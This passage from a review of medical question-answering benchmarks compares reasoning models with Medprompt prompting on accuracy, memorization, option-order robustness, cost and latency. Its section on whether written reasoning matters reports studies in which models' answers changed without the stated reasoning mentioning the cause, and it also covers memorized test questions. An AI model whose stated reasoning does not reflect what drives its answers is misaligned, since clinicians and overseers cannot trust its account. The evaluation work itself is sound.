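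None of this affects the comparison between o1-preview and Medprompt much. GPT-4 with Medprompt missed about 125 MedQA questions, and o1-preview missed about 65 in a single run. GPT-4's total was close to Med-Gemini's, so suppose it matched the key on 81% of the 94 faulty questions, as Med-Gemini did. It then missed about 18 of them. Even if o1-preview matched the key on all 18, at least 42 of the 60 questions in its lead would be sound ones. But the faulty questions are numerous enough to decide the ranking among models that score between 95% and 97%.

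### Memorized questions

Shao and colleagues looked for signs of memorization with a test called MELD, short for memorization effects Levenshtein detector. It works as follows:

1. A program cuts the text of a question in half, leaving out the answer options.
2. The model reads the first half and writes a continuation.
3. The program compares the continuation with the real second half, using the Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

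A common way to convert the distance $d$ between texts of lengths $m$ and $n$ into a similarity is $1 - d/\max(m,n)$. The words "fever" and "never" differ by one substitution in five letters, so they are 80% similar.

In the question about the man with painful urination, the first half might end with the trip to Cancun. A model could guess that a urine test comes next. But a model that wrote that the man has type 1 diabetes and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis would almost certainly have seen the question before, because it could hardly guess those details.

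OpenAI's models had median similarities of 20% to 25%, which is probably not much more than two unrelated English passages of the same length would have. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Llama-3.3-70B had much higher similarities, typically 60% to 90% on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and some of these models reproduced questions with over 95% of the characters correct. High similarities don't always mean a leak. Shao and colleagues checked some of them by hand on MedMCQA and MedExQA and attributed part of the similarity to standard medical phrasing.

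A low MELD reading is much less conclusive than a high one, because MELD's miss rate is unknown. A model may have learned to link a case's details to its answer without being able to reproduce the text. It may also have been trained on a paraphrase, or its developer may have trained it not to repeat copyrighted material. The low readings for OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini are therefore only weak evidence that the questions were not in their training data.

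The high similarity readings don't line up with reasoning training either, since they appeared in both QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and Llama-3.3-70B, an instruction model. Both models scored below GPT-4o on the full MMLU and MedQA sets in the same study, so if they had memorized the questions, it didn't help them much. R1 is more worrying because it had both high similarities and the best MMLU score (95.3%). Its margins over instruction models on public questions may partly reflect memorization.

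Zuo and colleagues reworded the questions in MedXpertQA to guard against memorization. R1 scored 37.8% on it and GPT-4o 30.4%, a lead of 7.4 points, compared with 8.0 points on MedQA. If R1's lead on MedQA came mainly from memorized text, it should have shrunk more, although the leads are hard to compare because MedXpertQA is so much harder. Rewording also creates errors, and expert reviewers had to correct options that didn't fit the question in 399 of MedXpertQA's text questions.

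Memorization could weaken the comparison between o1-preview and Medprompt, because the newer model was trained later, when more copies and discussions of the test could have entered its training data. o1-preview also scored high on the more recent Japanese exam, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of its ability, but it could still account for an unknown part of its lead on MedQA.

### Reordered and extra options

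A model that understands a question should give the same answer when the options are reordered. *Medmarks* ran most of its multiple-choice benchmarks three times, once in the original order and twice with the options shuffled, and recorded the difference between the best and worst scores. Smaller models' scores generally varied more, but option order also affected some of the strongest models.

Some variation comes from randomness in the model's output, so the team repeated the test with a fixed order on M-ARC, a small set of medical questions:

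| Model | Spread with shuffled options | Spread with a fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 11 points | 2 points |
| GPT-5.1, medium effort | 5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | 5 points | 2 points |

Grok 4, a reasoning model, was the most sensitive of the three, so training a model to reason doesn't reliably remove the bias. Grok 4 also lost more accuracy than its peers when MedBullets questions had a fifth option. A small loss is expected from guessing alone, since a model that can answer 60% of the questions and picks at random on the rest would score 70% with four options and 68% with five.

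The order of the answer choices can't explain the reasoning models' lead over Medprompt. Medprompt shuffles the choices between runs and takes a majority vote, which averages out much of the bias toward particular positions. A reasoning model that runs once doesn't get this correction, so the bias would, if anything, lower its score relative to Medprompt's.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, an audit by Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), reports a far larger effect. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on 200 MedQA questions fell from 76.5% to 32.0% when the options were shuffled. This resembles MedGemma's fall to near-guessing after a shuffle and is just as hard to believe. In *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics*, Wang, Holmes and colleagues (2025) shuffled the options of 100 physics questions five times, and GPT-4o still averaged about 90% and o1-preview about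 94%. GPT-4o-mini is a weaker model, but a mismatch between the shuffled letters and the answer key seems a likelier explanation than a real drop in accuracy of that size.

### Replacing the correct option

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test, replacing the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A clinician confirmed that the substitution worked for 68 of them. For the man with painful urination, the options would be lupus, tuberculosis, syphilis and "None of the other answers". A model would have to reject the first three options, and could no longer pick *Chlamydia* just because the word fits the case.

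*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) made the same change to about 13,000 MMLU questions, most of them outside medicine. It used a zero-shot prompt that did not ask for a chain of thought, whereas Bedi and colleagues asked every model for one.

| Questions | Model | Original | Correct option replaced | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (68) | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
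| | o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 85.3–92.6% | 48.5–61.8% | 26.5–36.8 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |
| MMLU (English) | DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 12 |
| | o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 24 |
| | GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 26 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 81% | 51% | 30 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 46 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% | 48 |

(Three instruction models share a row because the text and the table of the MedQA study disagree about which of them lost how much.)

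The two reasoning models averaged 7 points more than the four instruction models on the original MedQA questions and 29 points more on the altered ones. The sample was only 68 questions, but a change that large is well beyond chance. All six models were asked to reason, so the change also can't come from some of them lacking that prompt. Prompting for a chain of thought evidently did not help as much here as trained reasoning did.

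The MMLU results show the same pattern, with a smaller gap between the two kinds of model. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning, started below the ordinary Llama 3 70B and finished at twice its score. But GPT-4o's score fell only slightly more than o3-mini's, so robustness depends on more than reasoning training.

The meaning of the losses is less clear. Bedi and colleagues interpret them as a sign that models match patterns where they should reason. One pattern unrelated to medicine is that exam writers often use "none of the above" as filler, and a model that has learned this will avoid that option. Exam questions also tend to ask for the *best* answer, and ruling out three options is harder than recognizing the best of four. Neither study tested people on the altered questions, so nobody knows how many points a good medical student would lose.

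The part of Med-HALT that uses this same trick was one of the two datasets on which higher reasoning effort did not raise the gpt-oss models' scores. The robustness of R1 and o3-mini may come more from what they learned in training than from the length of their chains of thought.

In the radiation physics study by Wang and colleagues, all five models did much worse when "None of the above" was the correct answer, though o1-preview and GPT-4o still scored highest. The study also tested a prompt that asked for an explanation first and then a step-by-step solution. This helped the other three models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro rising from 24% to 68% on the 17 questions that required calculation. The scores of o1-preview and GPT-4o changed by only about a point, perhaps because the original prompt had already left them free to reason.

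These tests strengthen the case for reasoning models over plain chain-of-thought prompting, but neither the MedQA study nor the MMLU study included Medprompt. Medprompt's solved examples would probably help little, since their answer would rarely, if ever, be "none of the other answers".

Sánchez Salido and colleagues also see evidence of memorization in their results. They gave the models a private Spanish university-entrance exam, and 13 of the 16 models lost a smaller share of their score on its English version than on MMLU. That fits memorization of the public questions, although the two exams also differ in difficulty. They also report larger losses in a test's original language than in translation, where remembered wording helps less. This evidence is weaker, because on MMLU exactly half of the models lost a larger share in the Spanish translation than in the English original.

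### Questions without options

Patients don't come with a list of possible answers, so one check is to remove the options from the questions. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models 162 professional-medicine questions from MMLU-Pro, first with up to ten options and then with none. Without options, R1's score fell from 86.4% to 80.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 90.7% to 88.9%.

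Neither drop was statistically significant, but either could still be real. The published error counts imply that when the answer options were removed, R1 went from right to wrong on 14 questions and from wrong to right on 5. The net loss of 9 questions is 5.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.7, so the true loss could be close to zero or as large as 11 points. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 questions and gained 8, so its score changed little even though about one answer in nine switched between right and wrong.

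Open-ended answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice ones. The clinicians on the team judged 17 of Gemini's 18 open-ended errors to be reasonable answers that differed from the key. If all 17 counted as correct, Gemini would score 99%. That is surely too generous, because in most cases only one clinician judged the answer and "reasonable" is a low bar. Still, the clinicians' judgments suggest that the key limits scores on MMLU-Pro as well as on MedQA.

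The team ran the models through the website of Perplexity, an AI search service, and asked for citations. Gemini's open-ended answers came with 22 references on average. If the models searched the web, they may have found the source of a question or a discussion of it. The study also didn't include an instruction model, so it doesn't show whether reasoning models depend less on the answer options than prompted models do. It shows only that two strong reasoning models, possibly with a search engine, kept most of their score when the options were removed.

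### Whether the written reasoning matters

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning or a wrong answer through good reasoning. For *Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025), a clinician read R1's reasoning on the seven questions it missed out of 100 from MedQA. Much of the reasoning was sensible. In one case, R1 recognized a blocked artery in a leg, correctly identified a clot from the heart as the likely cause, and chose surgery to remove it. The expected answer was the step before surgery, a heparin drip. In another, R1 identified the enzyme hexokinase but got one of its two properties wrong.

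Reading a chain of thought this way assumes that it led to the answer. Xu and colleagues tested that assumption in August 2026 with 14 models and 200 questions from each of four benchmarks, including MedQA. They edited the questions by reversing a severity ("acute" to "chronic"), negating a finding, or changing the patient's age or sex. They also edited the chains of thought by cutting off the end, deleting or swapping steps, or altering a number, and then had the model continue from the edited version.

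One of the questions asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. After Xu and colleagues changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B went on reasoning about the acute form and again chose acetazolamide. For the 11 open models, they recorded whether the new reasoning mentioned the change and whether the answer changed:

| Model | Mentioned, same answer | Mentioned, new answer | Not mentioned, same answer | Not mentioned, new answer |
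|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 open models | 7.6% | 2.9% | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8% | 3.7% | 71.9% | 11.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 3.6% | 0.7% | 79.5% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 5.9% | 7.5% | 50.9% | 35.8% |

The headline figure of 72.9% is the share of cases in which the reasoning didn't mention the change and the answer stayed the same, so it doesn't measure how often the answer contradicted the reasoning. This outcome is often fine. A doctor who thinks that the patient's sex is irrelevant might not mention it either, and two clinicians who reviewed 197 of the altered questions found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them.

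The last column is more troubling. In one case out of six, the answer changed although the reasoning never mentioned the new fact, so something other than the stated reasons seems to have changed it. For the distilled R1 model, the rate was more than one in three. Some of these cases have a harmless explanation, since a small change to a prompt can lead to a different chain of thought for no medical reason.

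Damaging the chain hardly affected accuracy, with a median change of about zero across the 14 models. Xu and colleagues conclude that the chain doesn't determine the answer, but the damage was mild. Removing one step or changing one number rarely invalidates a medical argument, and the model could still see the question, so it could repair the gap. Inserting a false but plausible diagnosis into the chain would be a more demanding test.

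Xu and colleagues could examine the chains of only two reasoning models, each with 8 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about o1-preview or GPT-5, which hide their reasoning. The results don't change any score, so the comparison with prompted models stands. But they weaken one explanation for the reasoning models' lead, that the medical arguments these models write down raise their scores. Raising the effort setting on gpt-oss shows that more reasoning text produces better answers, but not that the answers depend on the text's content. A clinician shouldn't treat the chain as a record of how the model reached its answer.

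### What multiple choice leaves out

Multiple-choice scoring gives a lucky guess the same credit as a justified answer. On the dermatitis question with the missing figure, the best response is to point out that the figure is missing, but that response scores zero. MetaMedQA, one of the benchmarks in *Medmarks*, tests metacognition, a model's ability to judge what it does and doesn't know. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and concluded in their title that language models "lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning". R1 came out the same month, so their conclusion can't cover R1 or later reasoning models.

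Rankings can also depend on the type of task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest win rate of all 61 models on the *Medmarks* tasks with checkable answers. On the open-ended tasks, such as replying to patients and explaining a diagnosis, it came eighth out of 12, while GPT-5.2, which was fifth on the checkable tasks, came first. Other language models graded the open-ended tasks, so part of the change may reflect the graders' bias toward certain writing styles.

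Bajwa and colleagues report that a 2025 review of 39 medical benchmarks by Gong, Bang and colleagues found typical scores of 84% to 90% on exam-style tests and 45% to 69% on tests closer to clinical practice. These ranges come from different models and scoring methods, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much harder practice is than exams.

Shao and colleagues list things that exam questions omit, including the care of one patient over months, ambiguous symptoms, and evidence that combines text with images. Exam questions also supply much of the information a doctor would have to gather. The question about the man with painful urination states that he went to Cancun, had unprotected sex and had a negative urine culture. In a clinic, someone would have to order the culture and ask about the trip, and he might not mention the trip with his girlfriend in the room.

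## Cost and response time of prompting and of built-in reasoning

In October 2024, each improvement in MedQA accuracy cost about ten times as much as the one before. According to Nori and colleagues, GPT-4o with a few solved examples answered 88% of the 1,273 questions correctly for about $5. With Medprompt it reached 92% for about $50, and o1-preview reached 96% for about $500. Most of the $500 came from running o1-preview five times. Built-in reasoning has since become so cheap that it can cost less than Medprompt's long prompts.

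### What each method pays for

Providers charge for every token a model reads or writes, and writing costs more. The cost of one question is

$$\text{cost} = k\,\bigl[\,p_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}\,(n_{\text{reasoning}} + n_{\text{out}})\bigr]$$

where $k$ is the number of runs, each $n$ is a number of tokens per run, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. Reasoning tokens cost as much as output tokens. These were OpenAI's prices in October 2024, in dollars per million tokens:

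| Model | Input | Reasoning and output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| o1-preview | 15.00 | 60.00 |

Most of Medprompt's cost comes from input tokens. If a question with its options takes 200 tokens and a chain of thought takes 250, a solved case takes 450. Each call about the man with painful urination then contains five solved cases and his own case, or 2,450 input tokens, and GPT-4o writes 250 output tokens. Five calls use 12,250 input tokens and 1,250 output tokens and cost 4.3 cents, of which 3.1 cents is for input. At that rate, the whole test set would cost $55, close to the published $50.

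The five prompts start with the same solved cases, so a provider that charged half price for repeated text would cut this bill by about a quarter. The $50 apparently excludes the cost of building the example bank. Having GPT-4o write one chain of thought for each of MedQA's 10,178 training questions would be a one-time cost of about $30.

o1-preview pays mainly for thinking. At $500 for five runs, one run on one question costs 7.9 cents. Reading the question accounts for about 0.3 cents, and the rest buys roughly 1,250 tokens of reasoning and output. A single run of o1-preview therefore handles about a ninth as many tokens as Medprompt and costs nearly twice as much as Medprompt on GPT-4o.

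### The price of an extra correct answer

Raising accuracy on MedQA from 88% to 92% cost $45, or roughly $0.90 for each of about 51 extra correct answers. The next four percentage points, from 92% to 96%, added about the same number of correct answers for $450, or roughly $9 each.

The second figure combines the cost of a single o1-preview run with the cost of four more runs for the vote. One run cost about $100 and scored 94.9% with a plain prompt. Compared with Medprompt on GPT-4o, that is about 37 more correct answers for an extra $50, or $1.35 each. The other four runs cost $400 and added at most 14 correct answers, or about $29 each. So reasoning cost only slightly more per extra answer than Medprompt, and the vote made it look much more expensive. The $100 is an average over the five runs, and a plain-prompt run may have cost somewhat more because it used more tokens.

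Nori and colleagues also report that o1-preview was cheaper and more accurate than Medprompt on GPT-4 Turbo, the model used for the original 90.2% result. At GPT-4 Turbo's prices, the tokens counted above cost about $200, twice as much as one o1-preview run but well below the cost of five. Running Medprompt unchanged on GPT-4o cost nearly three quarters less.

Medprompt may not have been the best way to spend money on GPT-4o either. At 250 tokens per chain, the two-pass prompt that raised its score to 91.0% in the study by Florea and colleagues would cost about $5 for the whole test set, about the same as prompting with solved examples, which scored 88%. Medprompt scored 92%, but it would cost another $45 for about 13 more correct answers, and a one-point difference between two studies could easily be due to chance.

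### Agent methods and long chains

The advantage of reasoning was larger on the hard questions of MedicalAgentsBench. Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4o with agent methods cost 10 to 100 times as much as o3-mini with a plain prompt and scored about the same. The benchmark's scores for plain prompts are probably too low, so the comparison may understate o3-mini's value. The comparison covers only the cost of running the models. Developers don't publish the cost of training a model to reason, although users presumably pay for some of it through the token price.

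For tight budgets, Shao and colleagues recommend GPT-4o-mini with SPO, a method that automatically searches for a better prompt. This combination averaged 20.1%, only 0.4 percentage points more than the same model with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt (19.7%).

Reasoning models also differ greatly in how many tokens they use per question. In *Medmarks*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 used fewer than 500, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its thinking mode off. The open model GLM 4.7 used about 2,700 and had a slightly lower win rate than any of them. Long reasoning made Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview about ten times as expensive per question as the other commercial models.

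For open models, *Medmarks* estimated the cost of its whole set of automatically graded benchmarks, roughly 120,000 answers, at $2 per hour for an Nvidia H100 processor:

| Model | Win rate | Cost of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120b, low effort | 0.552 | $5 |
| gpt-oss 120b, medium effort | 0.577 | $11 |
| gpt-oss 120b, high effort | 0.587 | $78 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, instruction version | 0.569 | $37 |
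| Qwen3 Next 80B, reasoning version | 0.589 | $155 |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.620 | $937 |

At medium effort, gpt-oss 120b did slightly better than the instruction version of Qwen3 Next for less than a third of the cost, so a reasoning model is not always the more expensive choice. But moving gpt-oss from medium to high effort multiplied its cost by seven and raised its win rate by only 0.010. *Medmarks* did not tune its server software for each model, so small differences in cost mean little.

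### The same choice at 2026 prices

By September 2026, reasoning added only about 0.1 cents per question for GPT-6 Sol. *Jev in Medicine* ran the model on 2,823 medical questions for $6.87 with medium reasoning effort and $3.94 without reasoning. Reasoning produced 67 more correct answers for the extra $2.93, or about 4 cents per additional correct answer. At the same average price per question, running GPT-6 Sol with reasoning on a set the size of MedQA would cost about $3, compared with $100 for one run of o1-preview two years earlier.

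Medprompt struggles to compete with built-in reasoning on cost, even when run on a very cheap model. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on all of MedQA in October 2026. The cheapest model that generates text was Llama Maverick, an instruction model, which cost about 7 cents for the 1,273 questions with a short prompt and a one-letter answer. Medprompt's token counts would multiply this by about 60, to about $4, if output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, as they did for GPT-4o. That is slightly more than GPT-6 Sol cost with reasoning. This is a rough estimate, and a discount for repeated text could make Medprompt the cheaper option, but it no longer offers a tenfold saving to justify its extra steps.

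Raising reasoning effort also had little effect on MedQA accuracy. Freyer and colleagues tested three models at a low and a higher effort setting. The higher setting always cost more, but accuracy changed by only +1.0, −0.9 and +1.3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The best score in the study, 96.9%, came from GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort. Models now miss so few of MedQA's valid questions that the benchmark is poorly suited to measuring the benefits of high effort.

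The cost of matching GPT-4o's 2024 score of 88% has fallen roughly a hundredfold. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a decision model that chooses among given options without generating text, scored 89.1% for about 5 cents. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* reported a score nine points higher, 98%, for the same model on MedQA. That higher figure needs confirmation before it can support the conclusion that a model can match the best exam scores without long reasoning.

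Published costs can also leave out failed attempts, which a hospital would have to pay for. Freyer and colleagues repeated a request when a model returned no usable answer, and counted only the final attempt in the cost. These retries raised the score of one model, GLM-5, from 89.7% to 95.0%.

### Response time

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, but it generates its answer one token at a time. Medprompt's long prompts therefore add little delay, and its five runs can happen in parallel. A single chain of reasoning can't be split up this way. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, a 250-token chain takes 5 seconds and a 1,250-token chain takes 25, so Medprompt could answer sooner than o1-preview despite processing far more text.

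Reasoning models take longer to respond when asked to think step by step. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Meincke and colleagues found that this request added 20% to 80% (10 to 20 seconds) to reasoning models' response times, compared with a prompt to answer directly. It added 35% to 600% for instruction models, but only 5 to 15 seconds, because their direct answers were so quick. The request did little for the reasoning models' accuracy, so the longer wait was usually worthwhile only for the instruction models.

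Newer models respond faster. In *Jev in Medicine*, GPT-6 Sol's median response time on the four question sets ranged from 1.2 to 1.6 seconds without reasoning and from 1.7 to 3.8 seconds with it. A doctor asking one question would hardly notice the difference, but it could matter for software that makes dozens of decisions in sequence. Response times also depend on the provider's equipment and how busy it is. Freyer and colleagues tested three models at two effort settings, and one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, had a shorter median response time at the higher setting.

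### When a prompted instruction model is still the better buy

Some hospitals can't send patient records to an outside company, so they have to run an open model on their own hardware. The amount of computation then matters more than a price list. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) estimates it as

$$\text{operations per answer} \approx 2 \times N_{\text{active}} \times \text{tokens}$$

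where $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote a median of 2,124 tokens per medical question with reasoning and 219 without. Five runs without reasoning would total about 1,100 tokens, half as many as one run with it. If the hospital's hardware could handle the five runs together, the vote would be ready in roughly a tenth of the time.

A prompted model can be the better choice when staff need an answer within seconds, especially for short factual questions, where reasoning adds less. The prompts need to be short, however. Five copies of Medprompt's solved cases would add over 11,000 input tokens to each question and cancel out the computation saved by avoiding built-in reasoning, unless the software stored its work on the repeated text.

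Choosing a different model can save more computation than turning reasoning off. In the same Swedish-English study, Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning needed about 17 times as much computation per question as gpt-oss 120b. Qwen uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token, while gpt-oss uses about 5 billion and gained most of its accuracy from short reasoning. But gpt-oss needs memory for all of its roughly 120 billion parameters, so it can't run on small machines.

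Using less computation doesn't always save money. At $2 per hour, a processor costs $48 a day whether it is busy or idle. If a clinic asks it 1,000 questions a day, each costs 4.8 cents, with or without reasoning. Shorter answers save money only when the processor is near capacity, because they can then avoid the purchase of a second processor. Below that point, longer reasoning mainly increases waiting time.

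A bank of solved cases can also make an instruction model better value if the task has unstated conventions, like those behind PubMedQA's "maybe" answers. A hospital department with thousands of its own coded or triaged cases could be in this position, but it would need to try the same examples on a cheap reasoning model before settling on the instruction model.
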